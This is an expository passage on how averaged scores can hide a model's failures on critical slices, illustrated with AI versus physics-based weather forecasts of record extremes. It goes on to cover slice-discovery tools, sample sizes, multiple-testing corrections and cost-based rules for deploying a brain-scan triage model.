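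Selecting cases by the forecast also leaves loopholes. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems, A and B, where B receives A's forecast before issuing its own. If the agency scores only the hours for which either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B can raise its forecast to 20 mm whenever that is expected to beat A's forecast. If only A's forecast decides which hours count, A's developers can avoid the comparison by capping its forecasts at 19.9 mm.

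The test of HRES and GraphCast excluded every record that GraphCast failed to forecast (the failure that had first caused concern) and every false alarm that HRES alone raised. Nobody was gaming the test, but these exclusions mean it shows only which model came closer when both forecast a record. A warning service also needs to know how often each model forecasts one at all.

### The same forecasts, ranked three ways

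In October, Biegert, Zhang (who also led the April study) and colleagues (2026) tested how much the ranking depends on the score, in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and with a third AI model, Aurora. The forecasts started at 708 times in 2022 and looked one, three, five, seven and ten days ahead. The researchers checked all four models against the same weather data and scored the same forecasts in three ways.

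The outcome-selected error is the average squared error over the cases where a record fell. It is the April measure without the square root.

Taggart's threshold-weighted error covers all cases but measures error only on the part of the scale beyond the record. Let x be how far the forecast goes beyond the record and y how far the actual weather goes beyond it, with either negative if it falls short.

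| Result | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|
| Hit (forecast and weather both beyond the record) | (x − y)² |
| Miss | y² |
| False alarm | x² − 2xy |
| No record forecast and none observed | 0 |

The error is the average of these contributions over all cases. In the town, it is 0.4 for the honest forecaster and 18 for the alarmist, so the honest forecaster correctly ranks higher.

However, someone who always forecasts 36°C also gets 0.4, because the score doesn't distinguish between forecasts that stay below the record. It rewards forecasting the average outcome, so a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a record will usually score best by not forecasting one. The score is therefore unsuitable for a town that wants a warning at a 10% risk.

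The third score uses probabilities. A proper score is one under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it really expects. A common example for quantities such as temperature is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(outcome ≤ z)]² dz.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and the second term is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. To focus on records, an evaluator can integrate only over values of z beyond the old record, and the score stays proper. Averaging the ordinary CRPS over only the days when a record fell is not proper, because a forecaster then does best by forecasting as if a record were certain.

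In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS put the extremist back in last place, with a score of 0.575 against 0.018 for the best forecaster. But it barely separated the best forecaster from the one who always gave the long-run average, who scored 0.019. Weighted scores remove the reward for exaggeration, but the sample of extremes is still small, and in a statistical test the weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting real differences between forecasters.

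HRES and the three AI models each forecast a single value without probabilities, so Biegert and colleagues converted each value into a probability distribution based on what had happened when that model made similar forecasts. If a model has often forecast 38°C shortly before a record of 41°C, the converted forecast gives a record a higher probability when the model forecasts 38°C again. This corrects for a model's tendency to forecast too high or too low, so the score measures how much information the forecasts contain.

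Each score gave a different ranking. HRES generally had the lowest outcome-selected error for heat, cold and wind at all lead times, as in April. On the threshold-weighted error, it was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. On the converted forecasts, HRES did well at short lead times but no longer led consistently. Aurora was best for heat at ten days, and Aurora and GraphCast both beat HRES for cold at medium and long lead times. A separate breakdown of the threshold-weighted error suggested that the models contained roughly the same information about records, except Pangu-Weather, which contained less.

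The models' misses and false alarms explain most of this. The figures below combine all five lead times. "False" is the share of a model's record forecasts that were wrong.

| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |
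| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 were right. Aurora forecast 38, of which 27 were right. HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. The outcome-selected error excludes false alarms, which make up 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error for heat.

That second figure is so high partly because the threshold-weighted error counts a false alarm more heavily than a miss. If the forecast is 2 degrees below the record and the temperature goes 2 degrees above it, the error is 4. If the forecast is 2 degrees above the record and the temperature stays 2 degrees below it, the error is 12. This three-to-one ratio comes from the formula, not from the harm either mistake does. Biegert and colleagues warn that the score may not suit people for whom a miss does more harm than a false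 alarm. For heat or storm warnings, a miss should probably count more heavily.

The score may also favour AI models because of how they are trained. Developers usually train single-valued AI models to minimise squared or absolute error, so the models learn to forecast something close to the average or median outcome. The threshold-weighted error rewards forecasts of the average.

On these counts, someone who acts on the forecasts as issued should prefer HRES to Aurora for heat if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For cold and wind, the figure is about 2. Most warning services would probably consider a miss at least that much worse, so for them the April result points to a real masked reversal. But the reversal is largely due to a difference in operating point. A service using Aurora could lower its threshold by issuing a heat warning whenever the forecast came within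 a degree or two of the record.

An earlier paper supports the idea that AI forecasts contain the necessary information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of conversion to forecasts for 2020. GraphCast beat HRES for every weather variable, type of monthly record and lead time. The paper derived the conversion from the same forecasts it scored, so the result shows what a service could achieve at best. A fairer trial derived the conversion from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES stayed largely the same for the highest and lowest 1% of values, but this trial did not include GraphCast.

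### Which weather data count as the truth?

GraphCast won every comparison in that paper when forecasts were scored against ERA5. HRES does better when scored against the HRES analysis, which is ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the start of each HRES forecast. The two datasets often differ on whether a record was broken at all. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and the HRES analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both, according to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026).

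In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and scored HRES against its own analysis. This is standard practice, meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the two datasets. They also scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis, and HRES still performed best on the record-breaking events.

Van Velthoven and colleagues re-evaluated the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid and changed only the dataset used as the truth. The table gives root mean square errors for forecasts two days ahead, in degrees for temperature and metres per second for wind. Every column uses the same records, which come from ERA5.

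| Cases | HRES against ERA5 | GraphCast against ERA5 | HRES against HRES analysis | GraphCast against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| Heat records | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold records | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| All winds | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Wind records | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, the reversal seems to occur only when each model is scored against a different truth. GraphCast wins on both the average and the records when both models are scored against ERA5, and HRES wins on both when they are scored against its own analysis. Wind is the only variable that still shows a reversal when the models share a truth, and that happens with ERA5.

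The choice of ground truth also affects the test on cases where both models forecast a record. For heat records, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 versus 1.31), but HRES had the smaller error against its own analysis (0.90 versus 1.09).

This doesn't refute the April study's common test, because Van Velthoven and colleagues used a version of GraphCast that was trained on ERA5 and started its forecasts from it, so each model had one dataset that suited it. The operational GraphCast was also trained on the HRES analysis and still did worse than HRES on the records. Even so, a large part of HRES's advantage at short lead times could come from the data. Forecast errors have little time to grow in the first day or two, so differences between the two datasets can make up much of the measured error.

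### Forecasts that give probabilities

Forecasters usually estimate the risk of an extreme by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions or models. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated risk is 20%. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members, and several AI ensembles now exist.

Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier studies compared different kinds of forecast. HRES gives one possible future, while a single-valued AI model gives something close to the average of many. An average is rarely extreme, so the AI model will seldom forecast a record even if it has learned the correct probability of one.

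That explains the missing records well, but it can't fully explain HRES's smaller errors. Suppose a third forecaster in the town knows the odds of a record but not which days will have one, and so forecasts 42°C on a random tenth of the days and 36°C on the others. On the record days, this forecaster is exactly right one time in ten and otherwise 6 degrees too low, for a mean squared error of 32.4. The honest average has a mean squared error of 29.2 on those days. Whatever the outcome, a randomly chosen possible future has a larger expected squared error than the average does, given equal knowledge.

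HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on the records, or the AI models must have fallen short of an ideal average. In 2022 HRES forecast too many heat records, which helps on a score that counts only records that occurred. It forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so the more likely explanations there are a closer match to the data used as the truth or better information at short lead times. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of its own ensemble in more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random possible future would be above it about half the time.

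Their main comparison avoids the problem by testing ensembles against ensembles. They used two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and forecasts of heat over land in 2022. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). This score is proper and also covers the days without records.

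| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| The same, with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. The physics-based ensemble gave no warning of roughly four in ten records. A standard statistical correction based on the ensemble's past errors removed most of that weakness, so comparing AI models with the uncorrected ensemble exaggerates their advantage. The AI ensembles still had better Brier scores than the corrected physics-based ensemble.

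These results treat the HRES analysis, which both AI ensembles had trained on, as the truth. With ERA5 as the truth, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The researchers therefore also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. Against the station data, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead. These data are the best evidence in the dispute so far, although they showed more misses for every system. Half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

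Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, using ERA5 as the main ground truth. For forecasts two days ahead, all four had better threshold-weighted CRPS than the physics-based ensemble for heat records (by 18–34%) and cold records (by 34–41%). Three were also 16–19% better for wind records, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

They then found that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain for heat came from cases where no record fell. When a record did fall, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. The other three AI ensembles improved on both kinds of case. For the most extreme heat, more than two local standard deviations beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's weighted score was 61% better, but its score on the events themselves was 18% worse. Only 28 cases were that extreme, and the physics-based ensemble forecast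 about eight times too many of them.

Avoiding false alarms is a skill. But a city can't tell from a weighted score alone whether it will get a warning before its next record heatwave. It also needs the results for days when records were broken, even though those results alone must not decide the ranking. The concern is smaller for cold, because in the most extreme cases all four AI ensembles did better on the events that happened.

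### What is still in dispute

Both sides accept that the single-valued AI models forecast too few records, and that errors on observed records aren't enough on their own to rank the models. They disagree about why the models forecast too few. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, because they learn from the same historical data. The October results for heat and cold are evidence against that prediction.

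But they don't show that AI models can forecast weather unlike any in their training data. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be ordinary in another, and a global training set may include similar weather from elsewhere. A better test would remove certain extremes from the training data for every location and check whether the model can still forecast them, as Wessel and colleagues suggest.

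The evidence also covers few years and few kinds of weather. The studies of record-breaking weather used data from 2018, 2020 and 2022, and Wessel and colleagues looked only at heat. The April study left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable, so it provides no evidence about floods.

Wind is the least settled of the three. In the 2020 forecasts, HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever dataset was used as the truth. On the wind records that HRES and an AI model both forecast, the AI models were closer if ERA5 was the truth. The AI ensembles' advantage shrank for stronger winds and longer lead times. Two of the three that led at two days were slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble at ten days for the most extreme winds. Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel, and the case for this is currently stronger for storm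 warnings than for heat.

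## How are critical slices found, and how many cases does it take to trust a reversal?

Record-breaking weather is easy to identify because anyone can look up the old record. Most critical slices are harder to identify. Someone has to decide which cases belong, then collect enough of them to tell which of two models performs better on the slice.

One way to find critical slices is a hazard analysis, in which people who know the application list how and in what circumstances an error could hurt someone, before they test any model. For a driverless taxi, the list might include a child getting off a school bus and a road worker behind a row of cones. Each entry becomes a slice. If a slice is defined by something known before the model answers, false alarms still count, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. Every model is also tested on the same slices, and nobody has picked them to make one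 model look bad.

The list contains only what its writers thought of, though. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem, for example, by reviewing the cases a detector had missed. Several tools automate that kind of search, but they look for frequent errors rather than dangerous ones, so a person still has to judge how much harm errors in each slice could do.

### Searching by metadata

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool for data with labelled columns, such as age or country. The tool defines a slice by one or more conditions, for example "country is Germany and education is Bachelor's".

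1. Divide numbers such as age into ranges. If a column has too many different values, keep the most common ones and put the rest under "other".
2. List every slice that a single condition defines.
3. Compare the model's average loss (a penalty for wrong answers) inside each slice with its average loss on all the other cases. Keep the slice as a candidate if the effect size is above a chosen threshold.
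4. Test the candidates for statistical significance, starting with the largest, and report those that pass.
5. Add one more condition to each remaining slice and return to step 3, skipping any slice that lies inside one already reported.
6. Stop after finding the requested number of slices.

The effect size expresses the difference in loss relative to how much the loss varies from case to case:

effect size = √2 × (loss in slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere).

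Chung and colleagues give the example of a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its loss was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates, an effect size of 0.33.

A developer can adapt a search for a single model's hidden failures to look for masked reversals by replacing the loss with the new model's loss minus the old one's. The search then returns slices where the new model is worse. Chung and colleagues suggest this extension but concentrate on single models.

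Slice Finder prioritizes large slices because they affect overall quality most. It is therefore poorly suited to finding rare dangers, which may be grouped under "other" in step 1 or never reach the front of the queue. It also doesn't search within a slice it has already reported, although one part may be much worse than the rest.

DivExplorer, from Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis's *Looking for Trouble*, fixes the second problem by checking every combination of conditions that covers more than a minimum share of the data. The paper applies it to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The false positive rate was 8.8% overall, but 30.8% for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences. The minimum share still excludes rare slices. At 5%, used in one of the paper's examples, DivExplorer would skip the clinic's emergencies, which are 1% of messages.

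### Searching pictures and text

Images are seldom labeled for features such as "snow" or "chest drain". *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a network that turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, placing each image close to phrases that describe it. It then groups images that are close together and on which the model being evaluated made similar predictions and errors. Finally, it picks the phrase that best matches each group.

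Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 set-ups, each with a known slice on which the model did badly. Domino found 36% of these slices, and earlier methods found at most 23%. In set-ups where the model relied on a shortcut, simply sorting cases by type of error worked better than Domino's grouping step. The rare slices in these tests made up between 1% and 10% of a class, so the results don't show whether these methods can find dangers that occur once in a thousand cases. The researchers warn that such a tool could give a false sense of security.

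Newer tools do the same for language models. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to describe the skill each test question requires, then groups the skills into a tree. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of questions that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

EvalTree also found a reversal in the votes from Chatbot Arena (LMArena). On a branch about communication in sensitive contexts, the much weaker models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the requests on that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied. GPT-4 was probably the safer model there, so an evaluator who finds a reversal should check the scoring before blaming the model.

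*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for groups of words, in similar contexts, to which one language model gives a clearly higher probability than another. It found such groups even when the two models had nearly identical average scores. The differences concern things like archaic spelling and punctuation, so they show that averages hide detail but not that the hidden differences would cause harm.

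### Can people use what the tools find?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of photographs and describe where an object detector was failing. The groups came from Domino, a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or a random selection of the detector's errors. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general.

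| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The students found both tools' groups easier to describe than random errors, but descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct (60%) than the two tools' descriptions overall (61%). Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups, including one of broccoli on pizza.

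The researchers could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching photographs for the other 44. Those 44 probably include the rarest groups, so the study is least informative about the slices that matter most for safety.

Later user studies don't establish whether the slices these tools find are real. The study for *HiBug2* (2025) measured preference, and all four participants preferred it to its predecessor. *Divisi* (2025) reports that its tool helped 13 practitioners uncover surprising patterns, but those patterns would still need checking. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) sensibly suggests using discovery tools to propose a weakness and a second tool to gather every example that fits the description, so that a developer can test the whole slice.

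### How many critical cases are enough?

Suppose a model makes no errors on 300 critical cases. If its true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So its true error rate could still be about 1%. When a model makes no errors, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

Comparing two models takes more than a clean record. Statisticians usually choose a sample large enough for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. To tell a recall of 90% from one of 80%, the number of critical cases for each model is

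(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the significance level and the power. If one case in a thousand is critical, an evaluator who samples at random has to collect about 200,000 cases to get 200 critical ones.

| Aim | Critical cases | Random cases at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out an error rate above 1%, if no errors occur | 300 | 300,000 |
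| Tell 90% recall from 80%, separate cases for each model | 200 per model | 200,000 per model |
| Tell 90% recall from 85%, separate cases for each model | 680 per model | 680,000 per model |
| Tell 90% recall from 80%, same cases for both models | about 110 | 110,000 |

The last row assumes a paired test, in which both models answer the same cases. The standard method, McNemar's test, uses only the cases that exactly one model gets right, because the others don't show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each should get about half of the cases used right. The figure of 110 assumes that 12% of the critical cases are caught only by one model and 2% only by the other. If the models' errors were unrelated, the only benefit of pairing would be that both models could use the same 200 cases.

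In the psychiatric triage study, GPT-4o beat Llama 4 Maverick by six emergencies to none. The chance of a split at least that uneven between equally good chatbots is 2 × (½)⁶, or 3.1%. That would be fairly good evidence of a real difference if the two chatbots had been picked in advance, but not when they are the most striking of 105 pairs.

Researchers can easily overestimate what a small test can detect. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a paired test on their 253 questions has 80% power to detect a gap of 5 to 7 points. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20–30% of questions, as they assume, the usual formula gives 8 to 10 points. With a true gap of 5.5 to 7 points, the test would reach significance only about half the time.

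A reversal also requires one model to lead overall and the other to lead on the slice. Testing only the slice doesn't show whether the first model is really ahead overall. Both leads are statistically significant for the clinic's models, even without pairing. A's overall lead is 2.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), and B's lead on emergencies is 5.2 times its standard error.

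### Testing many slices

At a significance level of 5%, one test in 20 gives a false alarm when there is nothing to find. Chung and colleagues point out that with eight tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. With 158 tests, an evaluator should expect about eight false alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 158 slices, this raises the number of critical cases needed per model in each slice from 200 to about 490. The Holm correction gives the same protection and is slightly less strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of discoveries that are false instead of trying to prevent every false alarm.

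The choice of correction makes a large difference. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of language models under different instructions and settings, 41 of the 90 comparisons were significant without a correction, 17 with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and five with Holm's.

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg both require knowing the number of tests in advance, so Slice Finder uses alpha-investing instead. This method starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it after each discovery. Slice Finder uses much of the allowance on the first tests, which are on the largest slices, so it may have little of the allowance left when it tests a small slice.

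Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't make the measured size of a gap reliable. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 100 slices, with 50 test cases in each. By chance alone, the worst slice will typically score about 78%. On 50 new cases from that slice, the model will probably score near 90%. Picking the worst of many results selects for bad luck as well as real weakness, so the measured gap tends to overstate the true one.

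Cutting the data more finely makes this worse. Pastor and colleagues prove that when a slice is split, one of the parts differs from the overall rate at least as much as the whole slice did. They present this as an advantage because finer slices never hide a problem, but it also means they can only make the most extreme result look more extreme.

Johnson and colleagues suggest another reason why models appear to do better on slices from discovery tools when tested on new data. The tools search for errors, so from a group such as "trains at night" they may select mostly the photographs the model got wrong, even if it does well on the rest.

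The usual safeguard is to search for slices in one part of the data and test them in another. Zeng and colleagues do this with EvalTree, which makes no correction for multiple tests. Splitting the data works well when there is plenty of it, but with only 100 emergencies it leaves 50 for the search and 50 for the test, and neither half is large enough to distinguish a score of 90% from one of 80%.

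### Unstable rankings on small slices

In the test that Chang and colleagues studied, a model reads a Japanese company's answer to an investor and places it on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. Only two of the 253 answers are strong refusals, so a single answer moves a model's accuracy on that class by 50 percentage points.

Of the four models ranked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy with the balanced instructions, at 61.7%, compared with 55.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models were ranked by worst-class accuracy alone, Gemini came first under all three ranking methods and Claude came second, third or fourth. This looks like a masked reversal, but two answers are far too few to support one.

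To address this, they leave a metric out of the main ranking if the smallest class it depends on has fewer than 50 cases. They set this limit before ranking the models, so they could not choose it to suit the result. Even with 50 cases, a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

The second warning comes from *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026), which compared two models that predict whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. The study fixed 158 subgroups in advance and ranked them by a vulnerability index, which rises with the death rate and with the gap between the two models' AUROCs. The rankings on test data and on separate validation data had a correlation of only 0.032.

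That figure probably exaggerates the instability, because the validation ranking used only the AUROC gap and left out the death rate. But small sample sizes are another reason for doubt. Only 57 of the 156 subgroups for which Adu Bonsu could calculate power had enough patients, and none of those defined by three traits did. The top-ranked subgroup, heart patients aged 80 or over, had too few patients (581).

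The index also uses the size of the AUROC gap but ignores its direction. Chance gaps therefore add to the index instead of canceling out, which pushes small subgroups up the ranking. In a simulation with 25 patients and no real difference between the models, the method detected a gap 61% of the time. Without the direction, the study also can't show whether the model with the lower overall AUROC was better in any subgroup, so it is not evidence of a masked reversal.

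### Getting more out of rare cases

The most direct remedy is to oversample critical cases, meaning to collect more of them than random sampling would provide, and then reweight the results. Suppose one message in a thousand is an emergency. An evaluator could test 200 emergencies and 5,300 ordinary messages, then weight the two accuracies by 0.001 and 0.999 to get the overall figure. These samples give 80% power to distinguish 90% accuracy from 80% on emergencies, and 97% from 96% on ordinary messages. Random sampling would take about 200,000 messages, rather than 5,500, to yield as many emergencies.

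Skipping the reweighting can be very misleading. Chung and colleagues balanced a set of about 284,000 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, by keeping only 492 of the harmless ones. That may be reasonable for testing a search tool, but a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have 99% precision on the balanced data and only about 14% on the full set.

The main difficulty in oversampling is finding the critical cases. A clinic that searches its records for "chest pain" will find emergencies that are easy to recognise, so its estimate of recall will be too high. The clinic also needs to know how common emergencies are. Having people label more data helps with both problems but is expensive. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduced the labelling needed by having software choose which examples a person should check.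 On several slices of toxic comments, this method achieved competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the labels.

Evaluators can also write or simulate critical cases, which is often the only safe way to test how a car responds to a child running out from behind a bus. Well-chosen tests can be efficient. In *FailureScope* (2026), 50 tasks selected using a classification of known failures had a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for a random selection. However, a model may handle a simulated bus better or worse than a real one, and a high score on invented cases doesn't measure how often the model will fail in use.

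Partial pooling needs no new cases. It moves each slice's result towards the average of similar slices, and moves small slices the most:

pooled estimate = w × (slice's own result) + (1 − w) × (average of similar slices),

where w = (variance between slices) / (variance between slices + sampling variance).

Suppose recall averages 90% and its true value varies between slices with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a model catches 70% of the cases in a slice, the pooled estimate is about 83% when the slice has 20 cases and about 73% when it has 200. Pooled estimates correct for some of the bad luck in the worst slice, and Adu Bonsu uses them as a secondary check for small subgroups.

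But when a small slice really is dangerous, pooling makes it look safer than it is. If the true recall on those 20 cases is 70%, the estimate of 83% hides a failure much as the headline score does. An evaluator who uses pooling to decide which slices to investigate first should therefore also publish each slice's own result, with its sample size and margin of error.

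## Which measure should decide whether to deploy?

A hospital that has results for every critical slice still needs a rule for deciding whether to deploy. Each rule depends on a judgement that can't come from the data, such as how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, how many alarms staff can handle, or how low performance may fall for any one group. For most deployments the best starting point is expected cost, calculated over a range of plausible harms. But expected cost is an average and can hide a failure on a small slice, so the hospital also needs a minimum standard for the slices that matter most.

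### Five rules and two models

Suppose a group of hospitals wants software to flag brain scans with signs of bleeding, so that a specialist can check them at once while the other scans wait for a routine reading. The hospitals take 100,000 scans a year, of which 1,000 show bleeding, a prevalence of 1%. Children account for 5,000 of the scans and 50 of the bleeds. Of the two models on offer, A again has the higher accuracy.

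| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, adults | 80% | 90% |
| Recall, children | 70% | 60% |
| Recall, all patients | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| False positive rate, both age groups | 2% | 5% |
| Bleeds missed per year | 205 | 115 |
| False alarms per year | 1,980 | 4,950 |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 94.9% |

Expected cost adds up the harm from both kinds of error. If one false alarm counts as one unit of harm and one miss as k units, then

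expected cost per scan = prevalence × (1 − recall) × k + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

When k is 10, meaning one missed bleed counts as much as 10 false alarms, A's weighted errors total 4,030 units a year and B's total 6,100. When k is 100, the totals are 22,480 for A and 16,450 for B. They are equal at k = 33, because B raises 2,970 more false alarms than A and catches 90 more bleeds, which is 33 extra false alarms per extra bleed caught. An unnecessary check takes a specialist a few minutes and an unnoticed bleed can kill, so most hospitals would probably set k well above 33 and choose B. The break-even value rises as bleeds get rarer, so the totals should be calculated with the prevalence expected in use.

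Net benefit uses the same information but counts upwards from zero:

net benefit per scan = prevalence × recall − (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate / k.

For k = 100, net benefit is 775 per 100,000 scans for A and 836 for B. B is therefore worth as much as an assistant that catches 836 bleeds a year with no false alarms. Since expected cost equals k × (prevalence − net benefit), the two measures always rank models in the same order at a given k, but net benefit makes it easier to see whether a model is worth using at all. Flagging no scans has a net benefit of zero, and having a specialist check every scan has a net benefit of prevalence − (1 − prevalence)/k. With these two models, it is best to flag nothing if k is below 2.5, use A between 2.5 and 33, use B between 33 and about 818, and check every scan above that.

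Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the decision curve in 2006 to plot this comparison. It requires a model that predicts a risk for each patient. Flagging a patient whose risk is t has a chance t of preventing a miss and a chance 1 − t of causing a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the expected benefit and harm balance when k = (1 − t)/t. A doctor who acts on any risk above 10% is therefore treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

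1. Choose the range of thresholds t that doctors consider reasonable.
2. At each t, flag every patient whose predicted risk is at least t.
3. Calculate net benefit with k = (1 − t)/t.
4. Plot the results for each model, with lines for flagging everyone and flagging nobody.

The highest line at a given threshold is the best option for someone who would act at that threshold.

A third rule ranks models by recall at a fixed alarm budget, which is the share of all real positives found among the K cases with the highest scores. If the specialists can check only 2,775 scans a year, the number A flags, B needs a higher threshold and might catch 740 bleeds to A's 795. If they can check 5,835, the number B flags, A can use a lower threshold and might catch 870 to B's 885. The value of k doesn't affect either comparison, because with a fixed number of alarms, every extra bleed caught means one fewer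 false alarm. But k does affect how large the budget should be. Moving from A with 2,775 checks to B with 5,835 catches 90 more bleeds but requires 3,060 more checks, so the hospitals may really be deciding whether to hire more specialists.

The last two rules use the results on individual slices. One sets a minimum standard for each critical slice and picks the model with the lowest expected cost among the models that meet every standard. The other picks the model with the best score on its worst group, as in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. The table shows the results of all five rules.

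| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, k = 10 | 4,030 | 6,100 | A |
| Expected cost, k = 100 | 22,480 | 16,450 | B |
| Net benefit per 100,000 scans, k = 100 | 775 | 836 | B |
| Bleeds caught with 2,775 alarms | 795 | 740 | A |
| Bleeds caught with 5,835 alarms | 870 | 885 | B |
| Recall of at least 65% in each age group, then lowest cost at k = 100 | passes | fails | A |
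| Recall of at least 60% in each age group, then lowest cost at k = 100 | passes | passes | B |
| Recall in the worst age group | 70% | 60% | A |

The worst-group rule always favours A, but the other four rules can favour either A or B, depending on a number that somebody has to choose. Net benefit, for example, favours A whenever k is between 2.5 and 33. The minimum standard is especially sensitive to the number chosen. If the minimum is 65%, B fails because it catches 30 of the 50 children with bleeding and needs to catch 33.

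### Who decides how bad a miss is?

Many evaluators avoid expected cost because k is a value judgement. A surgeon, a patient and a hospital accountant may each choose a different k, and none can prove the others wrong.

But leaving k out of the formula doesn't avoid the judgement, because choosing by accuracy, for example, is the same as setting k to 1. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) calls choices of this kind "techno-normative", meaning that a technical decision also settles a question of values.

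People also don't have to agree on k if the same option is best across the whole range of their answers. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, by Ben Van Calster and 13 colleagues, gives a real example. The ADNEX model predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries named thresholds between 5% and 40%, so their values of k ran from 19 down to 1.5. On data from 894 women, ADNEX had a higher net benefit at every threshold in that range than giving advanced surgery to everyone or to no one.

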